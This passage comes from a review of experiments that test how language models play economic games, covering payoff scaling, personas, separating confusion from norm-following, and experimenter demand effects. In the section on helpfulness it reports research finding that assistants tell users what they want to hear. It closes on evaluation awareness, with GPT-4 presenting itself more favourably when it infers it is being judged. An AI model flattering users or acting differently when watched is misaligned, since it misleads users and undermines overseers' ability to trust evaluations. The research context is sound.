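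A ranking of the four outcomes doesn't determine how similar the players must be before a selfish player should cooperate, because different point values can fit the same ranking. Assuming that non-matching players defect, a selfish player should cooperate once b exceeds 1/9 if the outcomes are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0 points, but only once b exceeds 5/6 if they are worth 10, 6, 5 and 0. The models nevertheless followed much the same pattern as before, with less cooperation at the intermediate scores. Their written reasoning shows that they did this by filling in point values themselves, usually the standard 3, 2, 1 and 0 or a rescaled version.

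The models turned the preferences they were given back into a familiar payoff table and solved that instead. The prompt may have encouraged this, since only the payoff description was supposed to change and the similarity line still mentioned maximizing total points. Either way, removing the numbers from a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will reason without them.

### Multiplying the payoffs

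An experimenter can also keep the numbers but change their size. Multiply every payoff by the same positive number λ. A player who wants only points now compares λ times the old amounts, and the best choice stays the same. An inequity-averse player behaves no differently, because both of the gaps in the Fehr-Schmidt formula grow by the same factor:

λx_i − α·max(λx_j − λx_i, 0) − β·max(λx_i − λx_j, 0) = λU

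Scaling up all the points also does not change the effect of a weight w on the other player's points, but it weakens the effect of a fixed penalty k for breaking a norm, because k stays the same while the points grow.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this test on five commercial models, with each model playing a ten-round dilemma against itself. The prompt sets the game in a criminal interrogation, states the payoffs as penalties, and instructs the player to minimize its total penalty. Each player receives a penalty of 2λ if both cooperate and 6λ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the cooperator receives 10λ.

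Defecting thus reduces a player's penalty by 2λ if the other player cooperates and by 4λ if the other defects. Ignoring future rounds, a player whose norm against defecting has a fixed weight k cooperates with someone it expects to cooperate only while 2λ is below k. With k = 3, it cooperates at λ = 1 and defects at λ = 2. At very small stakes, even a weak norm should be enough to produce cooperation, and at very large stakes, the player should behave like one who cares only about penalties. Cooperation should therefore fall as λ rises, though not necessarily to zero, because a player who cares only about penalties may still cooperate in early rounds to keep the other player cooperating.

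The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves at eight of the ten scales, using figures from the manuscript accepted by the journal *Interface Focus*. Each entry covers 200 games in five languages.

| Multiplier λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from defecting on a cooperator | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
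| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 |

A fixed norm cost, k, predicts that cooperation falls as the stakes rise, and these results fit that poorly. GPT and Grok cooperated more at higher stakes. Qwen's cooperation fell, but only by a few points, and it still cooperated in 41% of moves when a single defection could save 2,000. Any k large enough to explain those moves would have produced near-total cooperation at the small scales.

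This doesn't rule out other kinds of norms. A player might judge the temptation relative to the stakes, so that its penalty for breaking the norm grows with λ, or it might follow a rule regardless of the payoffs. Either player would behave the same at every scale. The ultimatum offers that Araujo and Uhlig collected had seemed to fit a fixed penalty better.

The theories that predict no change also fail, because every model's cooperation varied with the scale by more than chance would produce. The variation ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku to 64 for Grok. When Han and colleagues repeated the Gemini games at four of the scales, the new rates were within 4 points of the old ones, so the variation isn't just noise between runs. People's behavior also changes somewhat with the stakes, but usually modestly, and mostly when the sums are large relative to their income. A switch from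 0.1 to 0.25 shouldn't affect them strongly.

Scaling the payoffs changed cooperation mostly when λ was below 1. From λ = 1 upward, cooperation varied by no more than about 10 percentage points for every model except Grok, for which it varied by 26 points. This agrees with the one-shot similarity experiment, in which Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 3 and 10 and saw no qualitative change. A points-based utility is therefore a reasonable approximation for some models when the payoffs are ordinary whole numbers, but a poor one when they are fractions.

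It is unclear why fractions should matter. Models might find them harder to read because the software splits them into different tokens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's apparent misreading of reduced penalties in Vietnamese fits this explanation. But adding a third decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by only about 1 point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by almost 10. Alternatively, smaller numbers might have less influence relative to the parts of the prompt that stay the same, such as the interrogation story.

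The effect of scale also depended on the language. Grok's cooperation varied by 86 percentage points across the scales in English, more than any other model's in any language. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximize its reward, an error that Han and colleagues kept for consistency with earlier work. Differences between languages may therefore reflect this error, but it can't explain Grok's variation in English, where the goal and the payoffs agree.

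### Telling the model who it is

The same prompts also include a persona instruction, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Half of the players received each persona, and neither player knew the other's. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one.

| Model | λ of 0.01 and 0.1 | λ of 0.25 and above |
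|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every stake size tested. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated in 7% of its moves when called cooperative and in 80% when called selfish. Its overall rate of about 43% is an average of these two rates, so it doesn't indicate a moderate inclination to cooperate.

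Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely reason. In game theory, a prisoner cooperates by protecting the other prisoner, but most people take a cooperative suspect to be one who helps the police. A model that reads "cooperative" in the second sense will choose the move that the experimenter records as defection, even if it reads the payoffs correctly.

This could also explain why Claude Haiku and Gemini reversed direction. If the story dominates when the penalties are tiny, a cooperative player sides with the interrogator. When the penalties are larger, the payoffs draw attention to the other prisoner, and a cooperative player sides with that prisoner. Han and colleagues suggest removing the story or the persona while keeping the payoffs, which would test this. The reversal does not generalize to every model. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the persona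 in the intended direction at every scale, cooperating 58 to 68 points more when the prompt called it cooperative.

Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell, whose work Han and colleagues cite, used similar prompts to test whether GPT models could play in line with descriptions of altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness. The strength of the effect varies widely. Personas barely changed most models' dictator offers in Cook and colleagues' experiment, but they outweighed visible payoffs for the Qwen models in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*. However, the prompts in that study and in the interrogation game give the model a story as well as a character, so neither result shows how much a persona would affect play in a J-and-F game without a story.

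## Telling misunderstanding from norm-following

Most mistakes in these games look like cooperation, though a model that takes "cooperative" to mean "helpful to the police" will defect by mistake. When keeping every token earns the most, a player can only err by contributing too much, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the only move that loses points. In the 1990s, economists had the same trouble distinguishing mistakes from cooperation in human players, and several of their solutions also apply to models.

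### Kindness and confusion in people

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, removed the reasons for kindness from a public goods game and measured the cooperation that remained. The 120 economics students played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed every round. Each student had 60 tokens per round. A token earned one cent for the student who kept it, or half a cent for each of the five members if contributed, so a student earned the most by contributing nothing.

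A third of the students received these earnings in cash. Another third received money based on how their earnings ranked in the group, from 95 cents for first place to 65 cents for last. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the prize money was now fixed, so the group could no longer gain from cooperation. Andreoni treated any contribution under these rules as confusion. The remaining third received ordinary earnings but also saw their ranks, in case learning one's rank changed behavior by itself.

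In the ordinary game, students contributed something 72% of the time. The figure was 57% for those who only saw their ranks and about 26% for those paid by rank. Andreoni attributed the 26% to confusion and the gap between 26% and 57% to kindness, while the gap between 57% and 72% could be either. Averaged over the rounds, this attributes 33% of cooperative moves to confusion and 43% to kindness, and leaves 23% undecided. Confusion's share fell from 81% in round one to 14% in round ten. The method can count kindness as confusion. One student paid by rank understood the game, kept everything for five rounds, and then gave all his tokens away to "give others a chance".

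Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used computer players instead. Twenty students played an ordinary game in groups of four, and 32 others each knowingly played with three computers. The experimenters fixed the computers' contributions in advance and showed each student the total before the student chose, so students had no reason to think they could influence that total. Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. The second figure is 54% of the first, so by this measure confusion accounts for 54% of contributions. The same ratio is about three quarters in the first round and about a quarter in the last.

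This calculation assumes that people are equally confused in both games. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the incentives may be easier to see when playing with computers, which would make their estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if some students contributed to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenter money.

Economists still disagree about the computer test. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divide into the same behavioral types whether they play with computers or with other people, which suggests that many apparent "conditional cooperators" are confused. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained its subjects more thoroughly and found that they gave more to people than to computers. It also suggests that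 social norms may be the main reason people give to computers at all. If so, the test misclassifies some norm-following as confusion.

How much confusion a study finds also depends on the question subjects are asked. Wang, Li and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximize their own benefit when the others had contributed 30 units, and no more than 4% of subjects got it wrong. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74% of subjects in one of the two experiments got another question wrong, even after passing a quiz. That question was whether the contribution that maximizes a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. Someone can work out the best contribution when the others' contributions are given and still believe that their own will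 influence the others.

### Asking a model about the payoffs

Most experiments with language models skip this step. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments and found that nearly all left out questions about the rules, perhaps because the tasks seemed simple.

Two studies from 2024 did include such checks. Six of nine models passed the payoff calculation that Ross and colleagues set before the ultimatum game, including Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. No value of α can explain rejecting an equal split, because neither player gets less than the other. Evidently a model can calculate the payoffs correctly and still not choose sensibly between them.

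In Fontana and colleagues' quiz, Llama 2 did poorly on questions about running totals until the researchers included the sums in the prompt, and then it answered almost perfectly. Its errors came from arithmetic rather than from misunderstanding the dilemma. The quiz included no question about which move would earn more points.

An experimenter can ask the model which letter earns more if the other player picks J, which earns more if the other picks F, and whether the best letter for a player who wants points depends on the other's move. The last question matters most in a one-shot dilemma. A wrong answer to it may mean that the model thinks its choice will influence the other player. In models, such a belief is not always confusion, because Kundu and colleagues found models that cooperated deliberately, arguing that a similar player would make the same choice.

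A model can also pass a comprehension quiz and still cooperate by mistake. GPT-4o would have done so in Tewolde and colleagues' games, where it sometimes named the dominant move and then randomized to stay unpredictable.

When Fontana and colleagues matched Llama 2 with an opponent that always defected, the model began defecting consistently within five to ten rounds. Its cooperation then rose again, and after round 50 it always cooperated, although the opponent was still defecting. The length of the prompt explains this better than a norm of forgiveness does. When the researchers showed Llama 2 only the ten most recent rounds, it kept defecting to the end, and a forgiving player shouldn't need a long record of offenses in order to forgive. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 handled long prompts poorly and fell back on a general preference for positive words and choices. Llama 3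 kept defecting even with the full record.

In Affonso's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. It would be a good candidate for the same test. If the pattern disappeared when the record of play was shorter or arranged differently, that would mean the model had been misreading the game.

A model may also contain more information than it can report. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games in which players lack some of the relevant information. They decoded estimates of the hidden facts from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. These estimates were substantially more accurate than the models' own statements, but the models didn't use them well. Choosing the best action given the decoded estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. So a model that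 answers a quiz question wrongly may still contain the right information, which may or may not affect its move.

### Taking away the other player

The most direct way to test whether a model prefers more points is to give it a choice that involves no other player. For the J-and-F game, the prompt could offer 3 points for J and 5 for F. A model that picks J can't be sharing, so it has misread the numbers, has no preference for points, or has some habit involving the letters.

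Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, used a solo test of this kind. Their prompt listed three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points. They measured how much probability each model gave to the words "best" and "worst" as descriptions of each option, across all 36 combinations of label order and point values. Only five of the 19 models rated options as better when they were worth more, and one of those, Phi-2, gave inconsistent answers for "worst".

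Only Solar, Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 went on to a disguised prisoner's dilemma about sharing an air conditioner. All but Gemma strongly preferred to cooperate. Because they had passed the solo test, a failure to compare values is a less likely explanation for their cooperation. They may still have misunderstood the dilemma, since comparing three prices in a list is easier than comparing four outcomes that depend on someone else's move. These were small, early models, and most recent ones would presumably find the solo task trivial, but the same reasoning applies to harder versions of it.

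Replacing the other player with a coin keeps the game as difficult as the original. The experimenter leaves the payoff table unchanged but tells the model that a coin will choose the other move and that nobody will receive the other player's points. Cooperating then can't help or repay anyone. If a model picks J, the cooperative move, in 45% of ordinary games and 10% of coin games, the presence of another player accounts for the difference of 35 percentage points. Using another language model as the opponent wouldn't work, because the model being tested might apply fairness norms to that opponent.

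In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who knew that their opponent was a computer still cooperated in about 60% of prisoner's dilemmas. Pilot sessions showed no significant difference from games with a human opponent. A language model trained on human writing may likewise apply social norms to a computer player, so a coin is better than a "computer opponent" for telling misunderstanding from norm-following.

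Another test keeps a real opponent but makes cooperation useless to them. In the J-and-F game, the model's own payoffs would stay at 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other player would get 2 points in every case. F is still dominant. Because the model's choice can't change the other player's points, a player who puts any weight w on those points also picks F, and so does an inequity-averse player unless β is above 1. A norm of helping the other player doesn't apply, since neither choice helps them. GPT-4o's mistaken randomizing could still appear, because there is still an opponent to be unpredictable to, but it would probably vanish in the solo test.

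### Labels, order and consistency

Some cooperation comes from a tendency to choose a certain letter or position, rather than from kindness or a misreading of the payoffs. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with actions labeled A and B. It varied the order of the labels, which label was the cooperative move, and whether the prompt told each player to prioritize its own gain or the common gain. It ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times.

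When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning, it picked A in 75% of its dilemmas regardless of the payoffs. It therefore cooperated 75% of the time when A was the cooperative move and 25% of the time when B was. An experimenter who used only one labeling could have concluded that the model was generous or selfish, depending on the labeling. When the model reasoned first, it cooperated about 43% of the time under both labelings. GPT-4o, however, chose whichever option came second in roughly 70% to 75% of its dilemmas, whether or not it reasoned first.

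Without reasoning, GPT-4o also cooperated in about 72% of its dilemmas overall. Half of the prompts told it to put its own gain first, so a model that followed its prompts would have cooperated half the time. Herr and colleagues think that GPT-4o was drawn to the largest numbers in the table rather than to cooperation. But a model drawn to the largest combined payoff makes the same choices as one that cares equally about both players' points. A test could distinguish these explanations by keeping the numbers in the table but telling the model that nobody receives the other player's points. Cooperation should fall after that change only if it came from concern for the other player.

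Randomizing the labels and their order, as Affonso did, prevents a habit of this kind from favoring one action but doesn't eliminate the habit. A model that always picks the first option will cooperate half the time, and its average will look like moderate generosity. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 final rounds, which on its own is statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, but random choice can't explain how reliably it retaliated against defectors.

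Consistency over many choices is further evidence against guessing. In one experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues, models divided 100 points between themselves and another player in 25 rounds, with different exchange rates between points and payoffs. The researchers calculated a score that equals 1 if maximizing a single utility function could have produced all the choices. GPT-4o averaged 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 0.999, above the 0.860 to 0.967 typical of people in comparable tasks. Random choices scored significantly lower.

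However, a model can ignore the payoffs and still get a perfect score of 1. If it answers "50" in every round, its choices exactly fit a simple utility function that spends half of any budget on each player. Results also depend on the answer format. When Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with a list of options, the scores of two smaller models fell, and the four models' choices changed in about half of the study's behavioral games.

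### Games that reward the fair choice

Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* explains that imperfect play automatically raises cooperation in ordinary public goods games, so experiments can't separate it from kindness. Raising the return on contributions removes this bias. If each token contributed to a group of four pays every member 1.2 tokens instead of half a token, contributors gain from their own contributions, so selfish players, generous players and players who follow a norm of contributing should all contribute everything. Tokens held back are probably mistakes, though a player who hates earning less than others and who expects the others not to contribute might hold some back.

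Cook and colleagues' pie game uses the same idea, because even a selfish player should divide the pot equally. In both cases, a model with a fixed habit of sharing passes the test without using the payoffs. An experimenter therefore also needs a version in which sharing lowers the model's own payoff and helps nobody.

Reversing the usual incentives can also show when a model is recalling a textbook answer. In the J-and-F game, one way is to lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 and raise the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 2. The prompt still looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but J is now the dominant action. It earns 3 points to F's 2 if the other player picks J, and 2 to F's 1 if the other player picks F. A model that picks F is more likely to be repeating the textbook answer, "defect", than pursuing points.

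Games with no famous solution also let an experimenter measure how a model's accuracy changes with difficulty. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* compares models and people on games that require different amounts of reasoning. All the models came closest to equilibrium when both players had a dominant action, and both models and people did worse as the games required more reasoning. Misunderstanding is therefore a less likely explanation for cooperation in a one-shot dilemma than for play that ignores several steps of backward induction.

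In Affonso's data, which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. But his games of coordination and strategic reasoning didn't test whether models understood the dilemma itself, so we can't tell from them which cooperative moves were mistakes.

### Correcting for guesses

A solo test gives a rough estimate of how much cooperation is guesswork. In an invented example, a model chooses the option with fewer points in 10% of solo tasks and cooperates in 45% of one-shot dilemmas. If its guesses are equally likely to land on either option, that 10% is only half of its guesses, so it must be guessing in 20% of the solo tasks.

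Suppose it also guesses in 20% of the dilemmas. Half of those guesses, or 10% of all the dilemmas, produce cooperation by luck. That leaves 35% in which it cooperates without guessing, out of the 80% in which it doesn't guess, or about 44%. With e for the error rate in the solo task and c for the cooperation rate in the dilemma, the corrected rate is

k = (c − e) / (1 − 2e)

Guessing accounts for 10 of the 45 original cooperative moves, or about 22%. The comparable figure from Houser and Kurzban is 54%.

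The calculation assumes that the model is confused equally often in both tasks. Dilemmas are harder to read, so it probably guesses more often in them. The table shows how the corrected rate changes for three invented cooperation rates if the model guesses in 30% of dilemmas instead of 20%.

| Observed cooperation | Corrected, 20% guessing | Corrected, 30% guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 0% |
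| 45% | 44% | 43% |
| 80% | 88% | 93% |

Guessing pulls the observed cooperation rate toward 50%, so correcting for it barely changes a rate of 45%. Guessing could explain all the cooperation at an observed rate of 15%, but at 80% it lowers the rate. Confusion therefore doesn't always exaggerate cooperation. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about people, based on an experiment in which players had limited information.

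Balancing the labels and positions of the actions helps justify the assumption that guesses split evenly, because a model that habitually picks the first option will then choose each action half the time. The payoffs in the solo task should also be about as large as those in the dilemma, since Han and colleagues found that rescaling payoffs can change a model's choices even when the game is formally the same.

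Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. A language model that always mistakes a one-shot dilemma for a repeated game may make no errors in the solo task, and the formula will then count all its cooperation as deliberate. An experimenter can hope that different people make different mistakes, but a hundred runs of the same prompt on the same model may all repeat one mistake. Statistical models like the one Abels and colleagues fitted can allow only for the kinds of error that the researchers thought to include.

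### What a model's reasons can show

Fontana and colleagues object to asking a model why it cooperated. They argue that an explanation requested after the choice only justifies it, and that a model that misunderstood the game can misunderstand it again while explaining itself. Reasoning written before the choice is somewhat better evidence, because it can affect the move.

A model can give a plausible reason for a choice that follows from something arbitrary, such as an option's label. Herr and colleagues give an example from the stag hunt, a game in which each player can hunt a stag, which pays off only if both do, or a hare, which pays something either way. When option B was the hare, the model picked B, explaining that it guaranteed at least 2 points. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model picked B again, although it was now the stag, and called it the safer choice while acknowledging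 that it could earn 0 points.

A model's stated reasons are more useful for finding mistakes than for finding motives. If a model writes that it is contributing to raise its own earnings when contributing lowers them, it has probably misunderstood the game. If it writes about fairness, it may be following a norm, or it may just be producing the kind of sentence that usually accompanies cooperation. Affonso collected 545,691 written explanations. In the one he uses to illustrate Claude Opus 4.6's style, the model cooperates in round seven, right after a defection, and its stated reason is that cooperation benefits both players in the long run. That reason concerns future points rather than fairness. The example is also unusual, because Opus rarely cooperated after a defection.

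A model's explanations are more credible when they change along with its play. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to strategy and defection in round ten, when their cooperation collapsed. Opus 4.6 still referred to fairness in the final round, but much of its cooperation also continued, so there was no comparable change to check its explanations against. A better test would be a version of the final round in which J gives the opponent nothing extra. If Opus stopped cooperating there, it would be hard to explain its ordinary last-round cooperation as a failure to see that the game was ending.

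## Demand effects, helpfulness and recognising the experiment

A model can understand every payoff and still pick the move it thinks the prompt's author wants. Martin Orne described the same problem in human subjects in *American Psychologist* in 1962. People who know they are in an experiment may try to work out what it is meant to show, and then act accordingly. His term, "demand characteristics", covers both demand effects and the effect of being watched.

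In a 2010 review, the economist Daniel Zizzo noted that demand effects can come from social pressure or from inferences about appropriate behavior. Subjects can make such inferences without wanting to please anyone. In an unfamiliar situation, they look for clues about what people are supposed to do. The instructions are usually the best clue, and they are the only one for a language model given a bare game prompt.

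### Asking openly for more or less

Experimenters usually hide their hypotheses, but De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told subjects what the experimenters wanted and measured how far behavior moved. For the weak request in the dictator game, they told dictators that they expected people who saw these instructions to give more (or less) than they normally would. For the strong request, they said that giving more (or less) would "do us a favor".

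De Quidt and colleagues justify the method with a small model. Let a be the player's action, such as the amount given, and v(a) the value of the outcome to the player. Let h be the experimenter's wish, +1 for more and −1 for less. The player maximizes

U = v(a) + φ·E[h]·a

where E[h] is the player's best guess at the wish, between −1 and 1, and φ is the weight on pleasing the experimenter. The natural action maximizes v(a) alone. A player chooses it if φ is zero or if the two wishes seem equally likely.

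The gifts under the two opposite requests are bounds on the natural gift if two conditions hold. First, φ can't be negative, because a player who enjoys defying the experimenter would move the gift in the wrong direction. Second, the open request must be at least as informative as the hints in the ordinary instructions. Suppose those hints give the player an E[h] of 0.6, toward generosity. The experimenter then asks for a smaller gift, and the player thinks there is an 80% chance that the request reveals the real wish and a 20% chance that it is noise. E[h] becomes (0.6 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about −0.38, so the player gives less than the natural amount, as a lower bound requires. If the player thinks there is only a 40% chance that the request reveals the real wish, E[h] becomes (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.4), or about +0.26. The bound then fails, because the player gives more than the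 natural amount even when asked for less.

About 19,000 people took part in the seven experiments, which covered eleven tasks. The table shows average choices in cents for the five game decisions, with a dollar at stake.

| Decision | Weak request for less | Weak request for more | Strong request for less | Strong request for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | 31.8 | 38.2 | 25.1 | 43.4 |
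| Ultimatum offer | 44.3 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 52.0 |
| Smallest ultimatum offer accepted | 36.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 47.4 |
| Amount sent in trust game | 43.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 53.5 |
| Amount returned in trust game | 34.8 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 46.9 |

Across all eleven tasks, behavior differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations between the two weak requests and by about 0.6 between the two strong ones. Dictators still gave a quarter of the money when the experimenters asked them, as a favor, to give less. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, which also included a dictator game, gave 2,254 people explicit cues and found no evidence of demand effects. So people's generosity in these games is probably not just an attempt to please the experimenter.

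Whether unpaid subjects are easier to influence matters for models, and de Quidt and colleagues found that it depended on the task. People dividing imaginary money responded to the requests about as much as people dividing real money. But in a button-pressing task, the strong requests had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who earned nothing for their presses as on people who were paid for them.

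### A range of 15 to 50

In an invented example, a model playing the dictator has 100 tokens and gives away 40 on average under neutral wording, 50 when the prompt asks for more and 15 when the prompt asks for less. If the two conditions hold, its natural gift lies between 15 and 50. The model's guesses about the user's wishes may therefore have raised the neutral gift by up to 25 tokens or lowered it by up to 10.

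This rules out a model that wants only tokens and shares only to please the user, because such a model's natural gift is zero. It doesn't show that the model cares about fairness, since a model that misread the game could produce the same numbers. It also doesn't show whether the model is more generous than people, because people typically give 20% to 30%, which is inside the range.

Stronger assumptions give a single estimate of the natural gift. If each request makes it completely clear what the user wants, and gifts change in proportion to E[h], the natural gift is the midpoint, 32.5 tokens. This would mean the neutral wording added 7.5 tokens.

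Comparisons between prompts are even more vulnerable to demand effects. Suppose the same model plays a version disguised as a currency trade, giving 10 tokens under neutral wording, 20 when asked for more and 5 when asked for less. Its neutral gift is 30 tokens smaller than in the first version, where its gifts ranged from 15 to 50. The difference between the natural gifts could then be anywhere from −5 (15 − 20) to 45 (50 − 5). This range includes zero, so the whole difference between the neutral gifts could come from the model guessing that users want generosity in one story and profit in the other.

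The method is harder to apply to an assistant than to a person, because an assistant may treat "do us a favor" as an instruction, while a person weighs it against the money at stake. If the model gives nothing when asked for less and everything when asked for more, the range is 0 to 100, which doesn't show what it would give without the request. Obeying an explicit request also doesn't show that the model was already acting on a guess about what the experimenter wanted. The weak wording, which only states an expectation, is therefore the better choice for models.

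A request may also change how the model interprets the task. A model asked to give less might treat the request as a test of whether a user can talk it out of being fair, and give more. This kind of defiance is rare in people. When de Quidt and colleagues had the same subjects choose before and after a strong request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved in the opposite direction. An experimenter can check for defiance in a model by comparing its gift after each request with its gift under a neutral prompt, using a new conversation each time.

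### Helpfulness as a motive

We might expect φ to be larger in an assistant than in a person because developers train assistants to satisfy users. Cook and colleagues argue that this may lead a model to give up the best strategy for one that seems more pleasing or socially desirable. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Human raters, and the automated preference models that developers use to score answers, sometimes scored agreeable answers above correct ones. Post-training that rewards agreeable answers also rewards a model for guessing what the reader would like.

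Wang and colleagues are less worried. They argue that models may have no intrinsic utility function and so have less reason than people to misreport their preferences, which is the problem that payment is supposed to solve. But a model can produce a demand effect without any motive to lie, simply by guessing what the user wants and supplying it. Wang and colleagues also warn that a list of answer options may let a model infer the purpose of an experiment and answer accordingly, which is one reason they recommend open-ended answers.

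In the J-and-F game, a wish to please the user can produce the same choices as a norm. Suppose the model thinks the user probably wants it to pick J. Picking J then adds φ·E[h] to its utility, so it picks J against a known cooperator if φ·E[h] is above 2, and against a known defector if φ·E[h] is above 1. The same thresholds apply to k, the fixed utility loss from breaking the norm. We can distinguish the two explanations only by changing what the user seems to want in the prompt, which should shift φ·E[h], and may change its sign, but should leave k unchanged.

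A model might please the user by giving them money or by looking decent to them. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested were at least as generous to a "Player B" as to the user, so they probably weren't sharing just to give the user money. But the user reads the answer in both versions, so a model that shares to look decent would share with Player B as well.

Which answer is helpful depends on how the model interprets the request. A bare game prompt has at least three plausible interpretations, and they predict different play.

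| What the model thinks the user wants | Dictator's gift | Smallest ultimatum offer accepted | One-shot prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decent answer | half | low, if being decent means not being demanding | cooperate |
| The textbook answer | nothing | the smallest positive amount | defect |
| What a person would do | usually between nothing and half | well above the minimum | sometimes cooperate |

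In Wang and colleagues' behavioral games, GPT-4o consistently gave $50 out of $100 as dictator and was willing to accept $1 as responder in all 100 runs. An inequity-averse player with a β above 1/2 and an α near zero would do this. So would an assistant that treats others generously and makes no claims for itself, or one that gives the decent answer as dictator and the textbook answer as responder. The behavior seems unlikely to be an imitation of people, who demanded significantly more as responders.

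Demand effects can therefore push subjects toward equilibrium as easily as toward fairness. In a 1985 ultimatum experiment, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton told subjects they would be doing the experimenters a favor if they "simply set out to maximize" their winnings. Critics objected that this was a request for the selfish play that the theory predicted, and de Quidt and colleagues later borrowed the phrasing for their strong requests. The sentence that Tewolde and colleagues used to give models their objective is open to the same criticism if the aim is to learn what models prefer without instructions. The criticism doesn't apply if the aim is to test whether a model will carry out a stated goal, because the sentence is then part of the task.

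### Recognizing the game and recognizing a test

Many models know these games from their training data. Cook and colleagues found references to the academic literature in their models' written reasoning. They also cite a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which more advanced models often recognized the type of game and recalled the theoretically correct strategy. A model that does this is more like an economics student answering an exam question than a player responding to incentives.

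Recognising the experiment doesn't determine what a model offers, though. Phi 4 and Gemma 3 both appealed to the literature on such games. Phi 4 offered close to half, and when Cook and colleagues pressed it on why it hadn't maximised its payoff, it said its choice was more in line with human behaviour. Gemma 3 offered nothing, called this rational self-interest, and acknowledged that others might not find it fair. The two models may have recalled similar research but guessed differently about which part the user wanted. Their explanations are better evidence that they have learned this literature than that it caused their offers.

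The reasoning that some models write before they answer can at least show different ways to read a prompt. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to find faults in surveys before people take them. They run a draft survey on 50 simulated participants and look for questions that the participants interpret differently in their reasoning. One question asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could spot it, and others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question therefore didn't separate exposure to AI-generated content from the ability to detect it.

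This works even if the simulated participants don't resemble real people, because a question with incompatible readings is faulty whoever produces those readings. A researcher could check a game prompt the same way, sorting replies by whether the reasoning treats the prompt as a moral choice, a game theory problem or a request to imitate a person, and then comparing the moves in each group. If nearly all the cooperation came from replies that treated the prompt as a moral choice, the average cooperation rate would mostly measure how often the model read it that way. Hazra and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always explain the final answer, so the experimenter should also reword the prompt to allow only one reading and check whether the moves change accordingly.

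A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, without recognizing the game. In an early study by Salecha and colleagues (2024), summarized by Cook and colleagues, GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and more emotionally stable when it could infer that someone might judge its answers.

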